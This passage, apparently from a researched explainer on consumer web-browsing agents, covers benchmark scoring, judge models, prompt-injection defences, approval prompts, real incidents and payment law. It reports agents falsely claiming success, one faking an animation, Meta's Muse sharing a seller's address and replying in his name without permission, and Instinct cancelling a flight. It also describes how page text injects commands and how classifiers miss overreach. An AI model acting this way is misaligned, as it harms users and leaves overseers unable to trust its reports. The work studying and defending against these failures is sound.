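Newer models do considerably better. Claude Opus 5 ranks first on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, completing 44.33% of tasks in full and earning 77.67% of the credit. If the tasks and the number of steps were unchanged, an agent would only need to cut its errors per step by about half to go from completing 20.6% of tasks to 44.3%.

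These results are hard to compare, though. Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark, also lists a 31.43% result for Opus 5 at the same reasoning setting, without explaining the difference. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, warns that the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 have different tasks and grading. It also lists an Anthropic run, with modified tasks and grading, in which Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of tasks. Neither site lists a score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra yet.

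Scores based on partial credit are much higher and shouldn't be compared with these. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which Steel.dev identifies as partial credit on a subset of the tasks.

### Recovering from an invalid step

A successful result can also hide errors made along the way. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents succeed after making a call that the software can't carry out. A prefix is the part of a run up to a given call. It is executable if every call in it names a real tool, supplies suitable values and meets the tool's conditions when the call is made. A fixed program found the first invalid call in each run, then checked whether the agent still completed the task.

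If *q* is the share of runs with no invalid calls, *s* the success rate in those runs and *v* the success rate in the others, then

P(success) = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *v*

The table shows the results for two models on 200 tasks from BFCL-v3, a benchmark in which agents call simulated software functions.

| Model | How the agent worked | No invalid calls | Succeeded overall | Succeeded after an invalid call |
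|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Step by step | 69% | 61% | 0% of 61 runs |
| GPT-5.4 | From an unchecked plan | 47% | 94% | 88% of 106 runs |
| GPT-5.4 | From a checked plan | 94% | 94% | 0% of 12 runs |
| Llama-4 Maverick | Step by step | 37% | 27% | 1% of 126 runs |
| Llama-4 Maverick | From an unchecked plan | 5% | 74% | 73% of 190 runs |
| Llama-4 Maverick | From a checked plan | 88% | 79% | 0% of 25 runs |

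With an unchecked plan, Llama-4 Maverick succeeded in 148 runs, and 138 of these (93.2%) contained an invalid call. About half of GPT-5.4's successful runs also contained one. The same AI model recovered from most invalid calls in one setup and almost none in another, so *r* in the simple model isn't a fixed property of an AI model. Some of the difference may come from the kind of error, since a call made too early is easier to repair than one based on a misunderstanding.

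In the checked setup, a second step reviewed the plan before the agent followed it. This prevented most invalid calls on BFCL-v3 but gave no consistent benefit on airline and retail tasks in another benchmark. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans made in advance may go out of date in those tasks, because the user's replies and other changes affect what the agent should do.

Invalid calls do little harm in a simulator because it rejects them and leaves the stored data unchanged. In one example, the software rejects an agent's attempt to delete a contact without the required identifier. The agent then looks up the identifier and tries again, which adds only a step or two.

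A live website may also reject a bad request, but repeated attempts can lock an account or trigger a bot check. A more serious problem is that websites accept many wrong actions. If the agent orders the wrong filter, the order goes through and no error message prompts the agent to correct it. Prefix executability doesn't count such an order as an error, because it tests only whether a call can run. The 93.2% figure therefore shows that agents can recover when software rejects a call, but it is little evidence that they can recover from mistakes the software accepts.

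### How an agent reports a false success

The model usually decides when to end a run, so the agent judges whether its own work is complete. It bases this judgement on the request, the record of its earlier steps and the current page. An error in any of these can carry over into the final report, so the report can be false without any intention to deceive.

One common mistake is to treat a successful submission as a correct result. In the OSWorld 2.0 expense task, an agent checked the account codes and bank charges and submitted the claim, but the finished claim could still have wrong fields or missing documents. A website's wording can cause a similar mistake, because "We have received your request" may mean that a hotel has not confirmed the room yet.

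An agent can also check its work against an incomplete list of requirements. If the $40 limit is no longer in its history, a $55 filter may pass its final check. Sometimes the agent produces a substitute that only looks right. GPT-5.5 was asked for a particular animated transition in a presentation and rendered frames instead of building the transition in the software.

How much a report of success tells the user depends on how often the agent also reports success after a failure. Suppose an agent gets 70% of its tasks right, always reports those as done, and does the same for 87% of the others, which was the rate for imperfect attempts in Artificial Analysis's office tests. When this agent reports success, the chance that the task is right is

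0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.87) ≈ 73%

The agent's report of success raises the user's confidence by only three percentage points. If the agent reported success after only 10% of its failures, the report would raise their confidence to about 96%.

### Four ways to check completion

A user or developer can check the agent's work in several ways, which differ mainly in the evidence they use:

| Check | Evidence | What it can miss |
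|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent's own account of the run | Anything the agent misread, forgot or invented |
| Postcondition check | The page after a step, compared with the intended effect | A wrong subgoal, or an effect the page doesn't show |
| Judge model | The request and the record of the run, often with screenshots | Details lost in a long record, or data the screenshots don't show |
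| Inspection of the site's records | The stored order, message or setting | A misread request, or a requirement missing from the test |

A postcondition check can happen during the run, while an error can still be repaired. Developers mostly use judge models after a run, to score it. Either check is weaker if the model that acted also does the checking from the same history, because a misreading that caused the error may also affect the check.

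The site's records are usually the best evidence that an order or booking exists. An agent can't open the shop's database, but it can open the order history and compare the item, price and address with the request. This takes a few steps and doesn't rely on the agent's memory of what it clicked. The check would show that the shop has an order for one R-7 filter, but not that the R-7 fits the fridge.

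A benchmark result also depends on how well the developers write the test. The XLANG team gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the test checks only the places along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route. A strict test can reject a correct answer that comes in an unexpected form.

### Judge models and the 2025 re-evaluation

In early 2025, some developers reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, the live-website benchmark. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested six agents on a new set of 300 tasks across 136 live websites and had at least two people judge every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four completed between 28.0% and 30.7%, including Browser Use, whose developers had reported 89.1% on WebVoyager.

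Part of the difference came from the tasks. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. In the main test, they also started each agent on the relevant website and told it not to use Google. Because they changed both the tasks and the judging, stricter judging can't account for the whole drop.

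But judging clearly contributed. WebVoyager's judge model used the agent's final response as evidence, and these responses often contained invented details, so the judge passed many failed runs. On the new tasks, this judge, using GPT-4o, agreed with people on 71.3% of Browser Use's runs. People failed 70% of those runs, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with them almost as often.

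Xue and colleagues built a replacement, WebJudge, which ignores the agent's final response and works in three steps:

1. A model lists the requirements in the request, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and the program keeps those above a set score.
3. It decides whether the run succeeded from the request, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

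The selection in step 2 matters most for long runs. A judge that sees only the last screenshot can miss a filter the agent set earlier, while one that receives more than 100 screenshots may have too much to process. Both kinds of judge agreed with people less often as Operator's runs got longer, but WebJudge stayed fairly reliable even at 80 steps.

On average, WebJudge's judgments matched people's on 83.6% of runs with GPT-4o and 85.7% with OpenAI's o4-mini. A version with a small model trained to choose screenshots reached 87.0%.

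A score close to the human one can hide many wrong decisions. With o4-mini, WebJudge gave Operator a success rate of 58.3%, only three points below the human figure, but it disagreed with people on about 49 of the 300 runs. Together, these figures imply that it passed about 20 runs that people had failed, and failed about 29 that people had passed. These errors partly cancel out when the scores are used to rank agents, but not when a user wants to know whether one particular order is right.

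Fixed scoring rules can also be inaccurate because they are too strict. In a set of earlier WebArena runs by Claude 3.7, experts judged 55.1% successful, but only 30.8% passed under the benchmark's own rules.

The judges in these comparisons are old models, and current ones may agree with people more often. But Steel.dev notes that scores on the 2025 benchmark still depend heavily on whether people, WebJudge or a developer's own judge assessed the runs. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which helped create the benchmark, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic judging. Human judging costs $3,500 for all 300 runs, according to Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*. That is affordable for a final result but expensive for a developer who wants to test every small change.

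Even a carefully judged success rate also doesn't show whether an agent would succeed at the same task again. The Princeton HAL team has paused adding new models to its *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard and is working on ways to measure reliability instead.

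## Permission: whose instructions count and when approval is needed

An agent can understand a request perfectly and still do something the user never allowed. Permission involves three separate questions:

- Who may give the agent instructions?
- Which sites, accounts and data may it use?
- Which actions need the user's approval at the moment of acting, even within an allowed task?

In the fridge example, the user gave the instructions and the agent was free to use the shop account, but it still asked before pressing "Place order". It could also have used the account to cancel every open order, which nobody had requested. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described agents that did more than asked without exceeding their access rights.

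### Why page text can pass for a command

A model receives its entire input, including the user's request and the page text, as one long sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user priority. But the same model reads the request and the page, and training can only make a sentence on the page less likely to steer the next action. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that a planning model that reads web pages is inherently vulnerable to such steering.

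An injected instruction, written to look like a command from the user, may come from the site's owner or from anyone who can add content to the site, such as a reviewer. But an agent can't ignore every instruction on a page. A shop may tell visitors to enter a postcode to see delivery dates, and the agent has to do so to complete the order. Roughly, a page may explain how to carry out the user's task but may not set a new one. This distinction is hard to apply when the user writes, "Do what the school's email asks." *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) separates trust in a source from trust in its content. A user who asks for an email from a particular address has endorsed the sender, but not necessarily everything in the message.

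Better training has made models less likely to follow injected instructions. In tests that Anthropic published in August 2026 in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, injected instructions that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, without additional safeguards. With the safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic was testing its own product, however, and attackers can adapt to its defences. Developers therefore also limit what an agent can do if the model follows the wrong instruction.

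### Fixing the task before reading the page

An agent can decide what to do before it reads anything an outsider could have written. *Trident* (2026) calls a planner "sealed" if the planning model receives no raw untrusted text. In a strict design such as CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, the fridge order would work roughly like this:

1. A model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: look up the filter's price and delivery date, and order it if both are within the limits.
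2. A second model, which can't take actions, reads the page and returns the price and date.
3. Ordinary software runs the program with those values.

Text on the page can change the values the program uses, but it can't add a step such as sending a message. The drawback is that the program's author has never seen the page, so the agent has all the difficulties of planning in advance.

*Secure-CUA* (2026) measured this loss of usefulness on 400 tasks from four WebArena sites, using three models and running each task five times per model. An unprotected agent completed 55.12% of the tasks, while a version of CaMeL for computer use completed 13.17%. Secure-CUA, the paper's own design, completed 53.55%. For each step, it writes a short program and commits to it before reading the untrusted content that step needs. It finds the right button using a view of the page with some content masked. Planning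 one step at a time is probably why it completed nearly as many tasks as the unprotected agent.

However, repeated planning can give pages more influence, because what the agent learns from one page may shape its next program. *Trident* compares systems partly by whether they limit how much the planner can learn from untrusted data over the whole task.

None of these designs can check whether the values on a page are true, so if a shop shows a misleading price, the program will accept it. Some tasks also depend entirely on outside content. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* tested its agent on 99 tasks in ten apps. Some of these tasks require decisions based on information the agent can't verify, and according to the paper, no agent can complete them with safety guarantees.

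### Limiting the sites an agent can use

Google's design for Chrome also limits which sites the agent can read and act on. The limits apply to origins, which are roughly individual website addresses. As Parker describes the full design:

1. The planning model proposes a site for the task.
2. A separate gating function, which receives no untrusted page text, decides whether the site is relevant.
3. If it is, the site joins one of two lists. The agent can only read sites on one list, and can also click and type on sites on the other.
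4. The browser withholds content from all other sites, including adverts and other embedded frames.

A web address can itself carry private information, so a fixed rule restricts addresses that the model writes to known public ones.

For the fridge order, the agent might be allowed to read the manufacturer's site but act only in the shop. An instruction injected into a product review then couldn't make the agent use the user's bank account, but it could still cause an unwanted purchase in the shop. If a task needs both email and a shop, the agent can carry information from the inbox to the checkout, because both sites are on its lists.

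Google started with a simpler version that kept only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Parker explains that the right balance is hard to find until Google sees how the limits affect real tasks. If the limits are too narrow, an agent that finds the filter sold out may be unable to try another shop.

Vardanyan argues more generally that code should enforce safety limits, because even a 1% failure rate is too high for an agent with access to email and banking. Vardanyan accepts the drawback that developers would build specialised tools instead of general browsing agents. Chrome's site limits are a compromise, because the browser enforces the lists in code but a model helps decide which sites belong on them.

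### A second model that checks each action

Even on a permitted site, an action may not serve the user's goal. In Google's design, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planning model proposes. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, so text on a page can't influence it directly. If it rejects the action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

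The critic's limited information makes it harder to fool but may also make it less accurate. If a shop's "Continue" button places the order, the critic might need the surrounding page to detect that. Parker gives no error rates.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a similar check in the company's coding tool. A classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action, receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier, and the results of the agent's actions, which might contain injected instructions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user allowed.

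If errors are independent, a task with 100 harmless actions has about a 33% chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). Usually the agent only has to try again. Dangerous actions that the classifier fails to block are more serious. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. A shopping agent would make the same mistake if it treated approval for one filter as approval for a subscription.

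Claude in Chrome uses the same mechanism to review actions such as opening a new site or entering text. The mechanism's error rates may be higher or lower in the browser than for coding commands, which differ a good deal from clicks on websites.

### Tracing an action back to the request

A model that simply decides whether an action "looks right" may apply different standards each time. In the work on misread payment requests described earlier, She and colleagues propose checking whether every part of an action has a source in the request, the tool's documentation or the results of earlier steps. They call this provenance. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, skips actions that only read information and asks three questions about the rest:

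1. **Is this the right tool?** A tool that sends money doesn't help with a request to collect $30 from Daniel.
2. **Do the values have a source?** The system would block a payment of $300 if the user had said $30. It would allow $1,700 for two months' rent at $850, because the amount follows from the request. It doesn't check text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.
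3. **Is this the only supported action?** A model looks for other actions that would pass the first two checks. It doesn't know which action the agent proposed, so it has no reason to defend that choice.

For a tool *t* with values *a*, the last condition requires that

there is no (*t*′, *a*′) ≠ (*t*, *a*) that also passes the checks on tool and values

If there is one, the system blocks the action so that the agent can ask the user.

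She and her colleagues tested this with 11 models on recorded runs from two benchmarks. They compared it with a single direct question about whether the action matched the user's intent, and with a single prompt that explained the provenance criteria. The table shows averages across the models.

| Measure | Direct question | Single provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
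| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Needless interventions, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Interventions in successful runs, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The Agent-SafetyBench runs mostly involve missing information, which the third check targets. The improvement on WorkBench was smaller, and ProvenanceGuard missed more cases than the direct question did when the checking model was GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rise in needless interventions wasn't statistically significant, but the test included only 34 runs that needed no intervention, too few to rule out a real increase.

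The system averaged 3.6 model calls and cost 1.1 cents per case, compared with 0.3 cents for the direct question. With one fast model it took 2.9 seconds, which is acceptable before a purchase but would be slow before every click.

A value can also have a source and still be wrong. The R-7 part number in the fridge example comes from the order in March, so it would probably pass the second check even if the household has since replaced the fridge. Results from earlier steps also count as evidence, so a false value on a web page could pass. The system is designed to catch honest mistakes rather than injected instructions.

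To use this approach on websites, the harness would first have to work out what each proposed action does. The approach uses tools with documented purposes, such as sending money, while a browsing agent often proposes only a click on a numbered element, such as "click element 39". WebMCP tools would make the action's purpose easier to identify because they come with descriptions.

### Logins that keep the password from the model

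The agent also needs a way into the user's accounts. In July 2026, ChatGPT's cloud browser stopped whenever a site required a login or payment, as that month's version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explained. OpenAI added logins in August. OpenAI's November version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the procedure:

1. ChatGPT pauses when it reaches a supported login page.
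2. A separate model checks the page and the destination of the password for signs of phishing, an attempt to collect passwords by deception.
3. The user can inspect the address and the live page before filling in the secure form, which keeps the password from the model.
4. ChatGPT continues in the signed-in session, which stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user deletes the site's cookies.

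Google's auto browse can sign in through Google Password Manager, which keeps the password from the model. The user grants permission and can withdraw it for each site. Claude in Chrome uses the accounts already open in the user's browser. Anthropic also offers a separate built-in browser that has no access to saved logins unless the user imports them. However, anything the user signs in to there remains available to Claude in later sessions on the same computer.

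Hiding the password from the agent means it can't reveal it or try it on another site. But a signed-in agent can do most of what the password would allow. If a user logs in to a shop to check a delivery and stays signed in, the agent could place an order during a later task. Deleting the cookies afterwards prevents this, but the user then has to log in again next time.

### What three products ask the user to approve

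The table compares the written policies for ChatGPT's cloud browser, Google's auto browse and Claude in Chrome. The ChatGPT policy dates from November 2026 and the other two from August.

| | ChatGPT cloud browser | Google auto browse | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Asks before a payment or booking | May ask the user to take over and complete the payment | Prohibited in every mode |
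| Messages | No separate rule, but asks before actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment | Aims to ask before sending | No separate rule, so it depends on the approval mode |
| Logins | User fills in a secure form | Asks before using Password Manager | Uses existing logins, but asks before granting authorizations or entering sensitive information |
| Starting work | Asks before opening a new site, unless the user changes the setting | Shows a plan for approval | Depends on the approval mode and side panel |

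So if a user asks all three to buy the filter, ChatGPT should ask for approval and then place the order, Google's agent will probably ask the user to finish the payment, and Claude should stop before buying.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three approval modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before it acts. In the older side panel, this means it asks the user to approve a whole plan, then asks again only for sensitive steps. In automatic mode, the default in the newer side panel, a model reviews each action, blocks unsafe ones and sometimes prompts the user. The third mode has no automatic review, but the list of prohibited actions still applies. Anthropic advises users to watch closely or choose manual mode when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

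Some agents need the user's approval just to open certain sites. Google's agent should ask before opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data, and Claude asks before opening financial sites, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, permission to open a site doesn't include permission to buy something there.

These policies describe what the companies intend, but the agents may not always follow them. Google says its agent "aims to" ask before sending communications, and lists an unauthorised purchase among its possible mistakes. Anthropic prohibits Claude from following instructions found in emails or web content. Taken literally, this would stop Claude from following the directions on an ordinary form, so the rule presumably covers only instructions that depart from the user's task.

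The rules also change quickly. 9to5Google (2026) reported that when auto browse launched in January 2026, users had to press the "buy" or "post" button themselves. By August, Google's policy for messages was to ask the user for confirmation. In about four months, ChatGPT's cloud browser went from refusing all payments to allowing them with approval.

### When and why people step in

The February 2026 study by Guo and colleagues shows when users want to intervene. Its 20 participants worked with CowPilot, an agent that lets the user pause it, take over and hand back control at any step. Each participant did ten set tasks from Mind2Web, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten tasks of their own choice.

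Participants did an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in a set task and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task of their own. These averages imply about 500 human steps in all, but the paper gives a total of 1,476 without explaining the difference. Participants' comments and notes pointed to three main reasons for stepping in:

- **Error correction.** The agent chose the wrong element, acted too early or repeated a step that wasn't working. In one case, it set a location filter before it had finished searching for the product.
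- **Preference mismatch.** The agent ignored a stated requirement, or its actions made the user aware of a preference they hadn't mentioned.
- **Hard sites.** The agent struggled with menus, CAPTCHAs or changing layouts. Some users also took over in advance to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo.

The study doesn't report how often each reason occurred, so it can't show which one matters most. Some users never intervened, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, and others repeatedly took control and gave it back. A single rule for when the agent should ask will therefore interrupt some users too often and others too rarely.

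Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would step in. Their best model was right at 85.3% of steps, but a rule that always predicts "no" scores the same, because users intervened at only about 15% of the test steps. A better measure is the F1 score for interventions, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed interventions and false alarms. The trained model scored 0.302, and a rule that always predicts an intervention scored 0.257. The paper's headline accuracy gain, between 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points, is relative to untrained versions of the models, which did far worse than always predicting "no".

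In a follow-up, 16 people used an agent that asked for help only when a model predicted that they would intervene. On average, they rated it 36.8% higher than the original participants had rated the first agent. Only four people had used both agents, and the ratings measured satisfaction rather than how many mistakes users caught. So people seem to prefer fewer, better-timed interruptions, but the study can't show that these make the agent safer.

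### Whether more confirmations make an agent safer

Frequent confirmation gives the user more chances to supply information the agent lacks, such as a preference they hadn't mentioned. It also lets the user catch errors before an irreversible action, which matters because automated checks miss some, as the 17% figure for Anthropic's classifier shows.

Removing the approval step can have serious consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Of these incidents, 80 happened partly because the user had chosen to approve actions automatically. Some of these users had turned off confirmation because a single session could produce hundreds of prompts.

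The objection to approval prompts is that people who see many of them stop reading them. Users of Anthropic's coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence, since most of the actions are probably harmless. The company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. During a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automatic check blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

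Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to make the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad approval. Knowing they were in a study, though not what it measured, may also have made them more careful. Even if people do considerably better with their own money and files, the decline during a session is a good reason to limit the number of prompts.

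It also changes the earlier calculation of when an agent should ask before a final submission. That calculation assumed that the user would notice any error. Let *e* be the chance that the order is wrong, *d* the chance that the user notices, *L* the loss from a wrong order and *c* the cost of checking. Asking is worthwhile when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

With the same 18% error rate and $1 cost, the threshold rises from about $5.50 to about $41 if the user notices only 13.6% of errors, and to about $111 if they notice 5%. These detection rates are for coding commands, and people may read an order more carefully. Someone who approves without reading also puts in less than $1 worth of effort. But an extra prompt can still make the user less attentive to the next one.

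The content of a prompt also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a question such as "Allow this action?" with no context doesn't give users enough information to decide. In 31 of the file incidents, users had approved a command whose effects the prompt didn't make clear. By contrast, Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the coding agent showed them. Plans are easier to judge than commands, and there are fewer of them. Users may also reject plans because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

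Approving a plan can't replace approving the final action, because the plan may not include the exact price or recipient. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. They found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on automated review they can't inspect, and that permission given in advance may not suit a later situation.

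It makes sense for browsing agents to leave routine clicks to automated checks and ask the user about the few actions that spend money, contact other people or are hard to undo. The approval request should show the exact item, total price, recipient and address. It should also show whether the user can reverse the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. The approval should apply only to those details, so if the fridge filter's price rises from $33 to $38 while the agent waits for an answer, the agent should ask again.

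## Mistakes that reached the real world and who bears the cost

In autumn 2026, several users of consumer agents reported mistakes with consequences outside the browser, such as an unwanted delivery and a stranger waiting outside a user's home. The errors arose at different points, which affects who can reasonably be asked to pay for them.

### Eggs, a keyboard and a cancelled flight

In November, the investor Matt Smith posted on X that 72 eggs had arrived at his house because of an agent's error. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes the exchange in Smith's screenshot. Smith had given the agent a photo of a shopping list, and it put four cartons of 18 eggs in the basket. When he asked why, it suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. Smith replied that the list did not include eggs, and the agent then wrote that it had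 added them "without any reason".

Neither explanation is good evidence of the cause, because the agent had found no note about the eggs in its records and was probably guessing about its own behaviour. It may have misread another item, or filled the basket from a plan that no longer matched the list. The agent also mentioned "the cart you checked out", which, if accurate, means Smith placed the order himself and missed the extra cartons. The whole account comes from his post, and Landymore doesn't name the agent.

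Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings and entered his address as the pickup location. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's reporting, recounts that when a buyer called Usman asked about a keyboard, Muse answered as Robb, agreed on a price and sent the address. Usman arrived hours later with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and didn't know about the sale. Usman left after 20 minutes, and an hour later Muse sent an apology, again as Robb.

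The main error concerned permission. Entering a pickup address suggests that the agent may share it at some point, since a buyer eventually needs it, but not that the agent may share it before the seller has accepted the buyer and the time. Robb says he never gave permission to share his address, and that Muse also accepted low offers without asking. Muse also failed to tell Robb about the sale or the meeting. If it had told him, he could at least have stopped Usman from making the trip.

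The Guardian heard from both men and saw their messages, so the sequence of events doesn't depend on one person's account. What Robb had authorised is less certain. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. According to 凤凰网's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), Meta's David Singleton wrote that Muse had followed users' direct instructions in other reports of this kind, but that doesn't establish what happened in Robb's case.

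There is less evidence about Instinct, another consumer agent. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) gives secondhand reports that it cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query and ran up a $200 no-show fee at a restaurant. If the user had only asked about the flight, the agent mistook a question for an instruction. The fee suggests that the user either hadn't authorised the booking or didn't know about it, but the report doesn't establish which.

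Yang's *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache* describes a milder case from one user, the venture capitalist Yuechen Zhao. He asked Instinct to look up hotels on Booking.com, and it also offered to fill in the booking form. This went beyond his request, but it was only an offer, which a user can turn down.

An agent can also be wrong about its situation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which its models acted on real outside systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation.

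### Why the cases can't give an error rate

The public can't calculate an error rate for these products because it doesn't know how many tasks they have attempted or how many errors they have made. Bot Mutiny reports 3 million downloads for Muse. If each led to ten tasks, that would be 30 million tasks. One serious error per 100,000 tasks would then mean 300 errors, and one per 1,000 would mean 30,000. A few news stories about such errors are consistent with either rate.

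The cases that become public are also unusual. People share a story about 72 eggs, but someone whose agent buys a slightly worse television may never notice. Repeated coverage can make one event look like several. The accounts by Bot Mutiny, 凤凰网, Sood and Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, all concern the same keyboard. Visa could calculate a failure rate from its shopping test because it counted every run, including the successful ones. The public cases show only that such errors can happen outside a test, and sometimes how they happen.

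### Existing rules on contracts and card disputes

When an agent makes a mistaken purchase, the shop has usually already charged the user, so who bears the cost depends largely on whether anyone has to pay the user back.

In the United States, software can make a binding contract. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as an automated program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing it, and allows such programs to form a contract even if no person was aware of the programs' actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A user therefore can't cancel an order merely because software placed it.

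The 1999 act does let people undo some mistakes. A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report it promptly, return the goods and have received no benefit from them. This rule suits a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a site with no review page. It fits poorly when the customer's own agent makes the error, and most shops have a review page anyway.

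A buyer could instead argue that the contract rests on a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this argument in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The court asked what the programmer on the profiting side had known, and found no ground for cancelling the trades. By that reasoning, a buyer whose agent ordered four cartons of eggs would probably fail, because the grocer has little reason to suspect a mistake. But the programs in that case followed fixed rules, and a language model's choices are much harder to trace to what a programmer knew.

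US card rules mainly protect people against theft and against shops that don't deliver. Federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A charge counts as unauthorised only if another person made it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority is the difficulty with agents, because an order from the user's own logged-in account looks authorised to the shop. If an agent is legally a tool, it is also unclear whether "another person" made the purchase. The user can dispute goods that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, but a grocer that delivers the eggs an agent ordered has delivered as agreed.

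Federal protections for debit cards exclude payments by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* makes the same comparison for agents in general. It quotes Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag: "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility." This is one executive's view of banks' practice, and his company has an interest in selling better checks. Kiplinger also reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by agents.

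Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so the user often doesn't need to prove that anyone made a mistake. The user usually pays the return postage. This right would solve much of the fridge-filter problem, but it wouldn't help with eggs or a hotel room, because it doesn't cover goods that spoil quickly or accommodation for specific dates.

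EU banks also have to refund payments that the customer didn't consent to. For online payments, they generally have to link the customer's approval to a particular amount and payee. This makes it harder for an agent to pay without the user's approval, but it doesn't help a user who approved a payment for the wrong filter when the amount and shop were correct.

### Signed records in the Agent Payments Protocol

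A dispute can be hard to resolve even when everyone has kept accurate records. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account but never received the instruction, which the agent's maker has. The payment service has a record of the charge. The shop may have accepted an access token (a code that lets an app use an account) that the user had approved weeks before.

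Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to give the parties shared evidence. It uses records called mandates, which carry digital signatures. A device computes the signature from the record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this key signed exactly this record, and changing even one digit of the price makes the check fail. The original design has three kinds of mandate:

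| Mandate | What it contains | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The user's limits, such as a maximum price and an expiry time, and the agent's restatement of the request | Purchases made while the user is away |
| Cart | The exact items, price and delivery details, signed by the shop and the user | Purchases that the user approves on the spot |
| Payment | A sign that an agent took part, and whether the user was present | Information for the card network and issuer |

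For the fridge order, the shop would sign a basket with one R-7 filter, delivery on Friday and a total of $38. The user would check it and sign it on their phone. If the shop then charged $48, the user could prove they had approved only $38. If the user denied approving the order, the shop could produce their signature.

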